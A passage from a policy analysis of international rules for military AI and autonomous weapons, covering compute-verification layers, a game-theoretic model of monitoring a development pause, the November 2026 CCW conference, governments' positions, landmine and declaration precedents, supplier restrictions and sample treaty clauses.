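Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Each layer is a largely separate way to check whether a company or government is keeping the rules.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they have done | Some features are common, but secure versions may need new chips |
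| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Could fit existing chips after more research, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and other readings show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved and needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple, with precedents, and nearly ready |
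| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Already possible, even without the other side's consent |

For a full check, inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as the company described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these four checks, so the whole system is only as strong as the weakest one. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at known sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones, a cheat could use a hidden site and face only a 20 percent chance of being caught.

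Some of the technical checks use the same logic as the drone sample. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen segments of a model's training on a trusted computer and check that the results roughly match. Sensors would then show whether the chips had used more power than the declared training needed.

The layers would become available at different times. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soon after governments signed a treaty. Taps and sensors would first need research, pilot projects and attempts to break them. Secure chips would probably come last, since companies need years to design and produce a new generation, and older chips would stay in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

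Redundancy helps if the layers fail for different reasons. Six independent layers that each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 88 percent of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on somebody who knows about the violation and reveals it. If only a few loyal people know, all three may fail together. A treaty that began with these personnel layers would therefore have less protection than it would if they were independent.

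### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Inspectors' work also gets harder as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, growing computing power lets a country that cheats catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. The model also shows how much inspection the two countries need and when it stops being worthwhile.

In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before paying for monitoring. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. Suppose inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months in which a response would still help. Cheating doesn't pay if

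$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1}{2.5-1} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

At the start *w* is 12 months, so the monitoring rate *m* must be at least 0.032. That gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, but it is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. After two years *w* has fallen to 5.7 months and the required rate has roughly doubled to 0.067. At the price Gan assumes, this much monitoring costs each country 1.8, while the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so both countries would rather race.

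Fixed deadlines therefore become inadequate. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a violation is quick enough at the start of the pause. A year later, the rival needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so the same inspectorate would be too late. With a two-month delay in responding, the agreement ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The treaty should either shorten its deadlines as chips accumulate or limit the chips.

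Rivals of similar strength have even less time. If the country behind has as much computing power as the leader but trails by six months in capability, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two would never agree to a pause at the assumed price, but they could at half that price. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify it, keeping the original agreement becomes more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

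These results depend on three assumptions. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, leaving out the military risk of letting inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Finally, Gan treats falling behind for a while as a decisive defeat, although in the same calibration a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the most advanced stage first.

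The agreement relies on each country's threat to resume its own programme if the other cheats, and that threat may not be believable either. If a race is as dangerous as the scenario assumes, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to wait, and then even thorough monitoring won't deter cheating. Gan finds that, with those higher risks, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

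### Rules that nobody can fully check

Some agreements survive with almost no verification. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect and on blinding lasers. States regularly respect these bans, though none of them provides for checks. Outsiders can also help to monitor compliance. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties rely heavily on a monitoring project run by non-governmental organisations, which publishes its findings.

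Rules of conduct for autonomous weapons could work similarly when a single violation gains little. A navy whose patrol boat fires without approval at a tense frontier wins at most a skirmish, and its rival can respond within a day by changing the settings on its own boats. A modest chance of discovery may then be enough to deter cheating. In the simple game about automating attacks, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed one-third. That is close to Gan's 32 percent, though both figures come from invented payoffs.

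The opposing argument is that a limit nobody can check puts whoever obeys it at a disadvantage. Expanding bullets and blinding lasers were never likely to decide a war, so their bans are poor evidence about a weapon that might. Bugos reports that when the INF Treaty ended, NATO called a situation in which only the United States complied "not sustainable". Esper (2019), in *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, said American missile programmes were still in their early stages because the United States had obeyed the treaty. Yet the Pentagon test-fired a missile beyond the old limit only 16 days after the United States withdrew. Putting a missile into service takes much more than one test, but a rich country could make up the delay.

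How much an honest country loses therefore depends on how quickly it can catch up. If a treaty bans only the use of autonomous attack, an army can keep tested software in reserve and respond quickly to a violation. Its rivals can do the same, which makes a sudden collapse of the treaty more likely. Gubrud and Altmann would also ban development and testing. Such a ban is easier to check because an army can hardly hide large trials of autonomous weapons. However, it leaves an honest army with nothing ready if a smaller violation goes unnoticed.

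In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argued that records, inspections and intelligence together should be enough, because the risks of cheating would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits are less hypothetical now, although the best evidence from Ukraine concerns terminal guidance, which most versions of the rule would allow. If drones that choose their own targets win battles, sealed records and occasional inquiries will probably not be enough to make armies comply, though they may be more than enough for patrol boats at a peacetime frontier.

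## Choosing a forum and a legal form that states will accept

A treaty can fail because the most important governments won't sign it, even if its definitions are good and its inspections are workable. Drafters can take five main routes to an agreement.

| Route | Who must agree | How binding | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Every party, since any one of them can object | Binding on states that join | Until 2028 just to draft a text, then ratification by 20 states |
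| Treaty through the UN General Assembly | A majority of those voting, often two-thirds for the final text | Binding on states that join | The 2017 nuclear ban took under seven months to negotiate and adopt, and over three years to enter into force |
| Separate treaty among willing states | Only the states that take part | Binding on states that join | The 1997 landmine treaty took 14 months from invitation to signature |
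| Bilateral deal | Two governments, sometimes also their legislatures | As binding as the two choose | SALT I took two and a half years, the 1963 hotline a few months |
| Political declaration | Only the states that endorse it | Not legally binding | Months |

The first three routes differ more in who can block them than in legal force. Even a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) binds only the states that join it. As of May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined its protocol on blinding lasers. A government that dislikes a new protocol could stay out and let the others adopt it, but it may still object because a widely accepted protocol would make its own weapons look illegitimate.

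The General Assembly can also adopt a text that a few governments have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try this too, but they need a finished text first.

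### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until after 4 a.m. on 21 November. *‘Killer robots’: Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (Reuters, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) recounts that Russia objected to the conference's agenda on the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to an account of the final document by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Procedure had also been a problem at the parties' 2025 annual meeting, which Reaching Critical Will reports lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

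Governments had several plans to choose from. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported in October that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed taking two years.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
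|---|---|---|---|
| The seven states | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but treaty supporters then gave up most of it in stages. Løvold describes how "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both of those wordings were gone. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

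The group's task has changed gradually since 2021. That year the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts may now write the whole document, although its legal force has not been decided.

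The missing word "negotiate" may matter less than the overnight argument suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee negotiated for several years and produced a binding treaty. But unlike the Geneva group, it had a mandate from the start to produce a convention, and it could vote if consensus failed.

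The experts will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the parties will discuss the experts' progress on 10–12 November. In 2028 the group must report on the text and recommend whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must adopt that report by consensus, so any party can block the text, the recommendation or both. If a party does so, the mandate provides no other way to finish the work.

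The group also has little time. It will have 20 days of meetings, while its predecessor needed 30 just to agree on the elements of September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts. Money is hardly the obstacle, since the UN puts the cost of ten days at $348,700, less than a tenth of the price of one Patriot interceptor.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems fair, since the conference endorsed the September elements and could easily have ended without any mandate. But the two sides postponed their main disagreement to 2028, and nothing in the mandate gives the opponents a reason to change their minds before then.

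### How many states want a treaty

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 to ask the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine states that abstained (日本時事新聞 and Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

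The request was firmer than the previous one, in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked the parties only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States has moved the other way. It voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, which only expressed concern and asked for a report.

A government could cast one of these 163 votes without wanting a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. Automated Decision Research monitors states' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument. According to Jurist, the campaign counted 98 during the conference that supported one or were open to negotiating it. By September, only 76 states, 70 of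 them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and the versions they had seen contained more than the final report does.

Seventy of 128 parties is still a majority, which would be enough to begin talks in a forum that votes and more than enough for a separate treaty. In Geneva, where the parties decide by consensus, one objection can block talks.

### The governments' reasons

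The **United States** wants guidelines that it can revise as technology changes and that armies can apply without waiting for ratification. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), it also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. It warned that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it.

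The point about speed is good, though a treaty can put its technical details in an annex that is easier to change. The point about separate rules is weaker. The CCW was designed to let states join its protocols one by one, and has worked that way since 1980. A voluntary guideline creates the same division when some armies follow it and others ignore it.

**Russia** sees no need for new law. According to the September transcript, it wants the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and considers discussion elsewhere counterproductive. It has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Russia has a veto only while the talks stay in the CCW, which probably explains much of its support for keeping them there.

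**China** told the same meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention, and wanted a mandate that all sides could accept. It abstained in October instead of voting no, which leaves it free to join a protocol later, or to blame Washington and Moscow if there isn't one. Its 2022 proposal to ban only weapons that combine five bad features suggests it would accept a treaty if the ban were narrow enough.

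India considers a binding treaty premature. It voted against the 2023 resolution because it thought a second process would duplicate the work of the CCW, where the main military powers take part. It also has reason to be cautious because it borders both China and Pakistan. Pakistan supports a ban, and a treaty that bound India and Pakistan but not China would suit Pakistan better than India.

European states disagree about a protocol. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined the proposal for one within a year, and Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Austria argued in September that another round of talks without a clear aim would settle nothing, and Belgium warned that failure would damage confidence in the CCW. Britain did not ask for a protocol in its statement, and put more weight on preserving the September consensus and on a plan with broad support.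 A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 percent of British respondents wanted one, but few voters are likely to choose a government on this issue.

The **group seeking a binding treaty** includes most of Latin America and Africa as well as the seven states. Its members think the laws of war were written for human decisions, and that years of discussion have let the weapons spread. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The seven want to settle the remaining disputes during negotiations rather than debate them again beforehand. The Red Cross wants those negotiations to take up the two bans it proposed in 2021, which the September report left out.

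Some governments fall between these camps. Japan said in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, but it asked for "effective rules" instead of binding ones. It wanted every country with advanced technology to take part. Japan's neighbours include China, Russia and North Korea, and a treaty without them would restrict Japan's forces but not theirs.

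### Landmines and the way out of Geneva

The expert group's chair, In den Bosch, warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). States did this with anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning them. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and refused an American request for an exception in Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

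The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though they have risen since. The treaty also seems to have influenced some governments outside it. The United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once since 1991, but in November 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

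Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never gave up its mines. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Ukraine, already at war, said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

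The earlier gains remain despite the withdrawals, since most parties are still in the treaty and millions of mines no longer exist. But the withdrawals show that when a dangerous neighbour has not joined a treaty, the treaty may last only while that neighbour seems unlikely to attack. Governments that want mines back to defend their eastern borders would probably hesitate to give up drones that can find a tank without a radio link.

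Landmines were a favourable case for other reasons too. Many armies thought they could fight well enough without them. Mines leave visible victims and evidence that anybody can dig up, and campaigners could monitor the treaty without entering a military base. An autonomous drone may be worth much more to an army, and violations are much harder to see.

Leaving the CCW can also make a later compromise there harder. After the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, Norway and other states made a separate treaty that banned them in 2008. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India were willing to accept a weaker CCW protocol, which would have covered most of the world's stockpiles. About 50 states refused because they feared it would legitimise weapons they had already banned, and the CCW's consensus rule allowed them to block it.

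### Declarations and summits

A political declaration does not need ratification. The United States launched one on military AI in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. It asks governments to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems across their life cycle, and to be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave unexpectedly, but it does not forbid any weapon.

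A non-binding text can still have some effect. An army that adopts its testing provisions needs procedures and staff, which tend to remain when the minister changes. Officers from different countries can compare methods without first agreeing on what the law requires. But a government can drop its promise as easily as it made it, and a rival has no legal ground for complaint. The United States, for example, dropped the nuclear pledge that appeared in its first draft.

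Support for the declarations made at summits on responsible military AI has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The lack of legal obligations was therefore not enough to keep the two most important countries involved. Anyone who proposes voluntary rules as the realistic alternative to a treaty has to explain why the same governments would honour them.

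### Limits set by suppliers

A company can refuse to supply a system for certain uses without foreign governments' consent. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that could give a foreign enemy access.

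Anthropic went to court. In March, a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The company objected to autonomous weapons because, as its chief executive, Amodei, wrote, current models were not reliable enough for the task. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The restriction could therefore lapse when the models improve, unlike a rule based on the dignity argument.

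The department argued that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how armed forces operate within the law. This is partly persuasive, since few people would want a company to decide which wars its country may fight. But the law doesn't clearly require a human to approve each attack, so "any lawful purpose" allows a great deal. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the break. The agreement barred the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control, so a change of policy could loosen the limit.

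Supplier limits also fail when another supplier is willing. After staff protests, Google let its Pentagon contract for analysing drone video lapse in 2019, and other companies took over the work. Google had promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Small attack drones hardly depend on such companies, because their guidance can run on cheap modules. A supplier's refusal matters most for the large models used to analyse intelligence and nominate targets, because few companies can build them. A treaty could protect such refusals by forbidding governments to punish a company that declines to help break the treaty's rules.

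### Matching the route to the decision

Governments need not negotiate every decision reserved for humans in the same forum. Rules for patrol boats at a tense frontier concern two navies, which can agree on them as Washington and Moscow did in 1972. The few governments with nuclear weapons can also negotiate rules on launching them among themselves, especially as they have already made similar pledges. Limits on training the most advanced AI models depend chiefly on the United States and China. The rule on attacking people needs a wider forum, because dozens of countries can make or buy the weapons.

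For that rule, a rough calculation can help a foreign ministry decide whether to wait for Geneva. Let *p* be the chance that a route produces a treaty, *c* the share of the world's autonomous weapons that its parties hold, and *s* the share of harmful attacks by those weapons that its rules would prevent. If harm is proportional to the number of weapons, the expected share of all harmful attacks prevented is

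$$V = p \times c \times s$$

Suppose a CCW protocol has a 20 percent chance of success and would cover 90 percent of the weapons, but its weak terms would prevent only 30 percent of the harm those weapons do. Then *V* is 0.054. A separate treaty might have an 80 percent chance of success, cover 20 percent of the weapons and prevent 60 percent of their harm, which gives 0.096. With these invented figures, the separate treaty is better as long as its members hold more than about 11 percent of the weapons. They may hold less than that if Ukraine, Israel, Türkiye and the great powers all stay out.

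The sum leaves out how each treaty affects outsiders. A separate treaty might shame them into restraint, as the landmine treaty partly did, or persuade them that the CCW no longer needs their cooperation. The sum also treats the routes as alternatives, although supporters can use the Geneva sessions to improve a text and take it to the General Assembly if one government blocks it in 2028. They should write a complete draft with definitions and prohibitions during 2027 rather than spend both years arguing over the title. Russia may expect this and block the draft earlier.

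### Clauses that keep a treaty current

The CCW holds review conferences every five years, which is slow for software, and the next is due in 2031. If training becomes six times as efficient every year, a computing threshold left unchanged for five years will be out by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. A review every two years would reduce this factor to 36, which is still too large for a threshold, but a two-year interval is reasonable for definitions and procedures.

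A treaty's annexes can be amended faster than its main text. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its schedules, which list the most dangerous chemicals, without ratifying the whole treaty again. In November 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in England the year before, and the change took effect the following June. A treaty on algorithms could put test methods, maximum search areas and computing thresholds in an annex. The decisions reserved for humans belong in the main text, where a government would have to argue openly for removing one.

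A treaty also needs a rule for when it enters into force. The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban in 1996 after India had blocked it in another consensus forum. But the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, including India, and has still not entered into force. Requiring a set number of ratifications from any states, as the landmine treaty did with 40, prevents a single state from blocking entry into force. A country that fears a particular rival could make its own ratification depend on the rival's.

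A harder choice is whether to let states withdraw during a war. The ABM Treaty let a party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The landmine treaty also requires six months' notice, but a state at war when the period ends remains bound until the war is over. This stops a government from dropping the rule when civilians most need it. It also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, which may have encouraged Russia's neighbours to leave when they did.

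A set of final clauses might read:

> 1. The Parties shall hold a review conference every two years.
> 2. The Parties may amend the technical annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after 90 days, except for a Party that objects in writing.
> 3. No change to the annex may transfer a reserved decision to software.
> 4. This treaty enters into force six months after the fortieth ratification.
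> 5. A Party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. Inspections continue during that period.
> 6. If the withdrawing Party is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it remains bound by the rules on attacks against people until the conflict is over. Its other obligations end with the notice period.

Under paragraph 2, parties could end up with different thresholds, but a single objector could no longer stop everyone else. The notice period in paragraph 5 is 12 months, which is how long a rival needs to catch up at the start of a pause in Gan's model. It would protect states from a sudden open withdrawal, but not from secret cheating.

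Paragraph 6 is a compromise for countries like Finland. A state under attack could drop the limits on striking unoccupied equipment but would still need a person to approve each attack on people. Civilians near the front, who did not choose the invader's rules, would be the first to suffer if the defender abandoned that requirement. The defender's generals may still call it unfair if the invader has no such rule.
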